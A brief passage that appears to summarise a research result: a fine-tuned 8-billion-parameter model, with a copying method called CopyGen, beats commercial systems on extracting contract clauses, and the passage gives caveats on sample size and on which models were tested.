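On contracts, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters did far better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the three commercial systems tested. All of that gain came from fine-tuning. CopyGen made the fine-tuned model almost four times as fast on contracts but no more accurate, although it did improve accuracy on random strings.

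DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced random strings almost perfectly, so its low score on contracts probably doesn't come from miscopied characters. The contract task also requires choosing where a clause begins and ends and putting it in a set format, and a mistake in either counts as a complete failure. Fine-tuning on 658 contract examples would teach these conventions. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained CopyGen only on articles and code, Qwen3-8B's score on contracts stayed at 16.3%.

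A simple rule that always copied the longest match from the source scored 0% on contracts and 12% on articles because it had no way to determine where to stop. Its outputs would have had a very high density.

The other two commercial systems, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, are small models from 2025, so the 56% is weak evidence of how the strongest current models would perform. It is also uncertain by about eight points either way, because the contract test had only 141 items.
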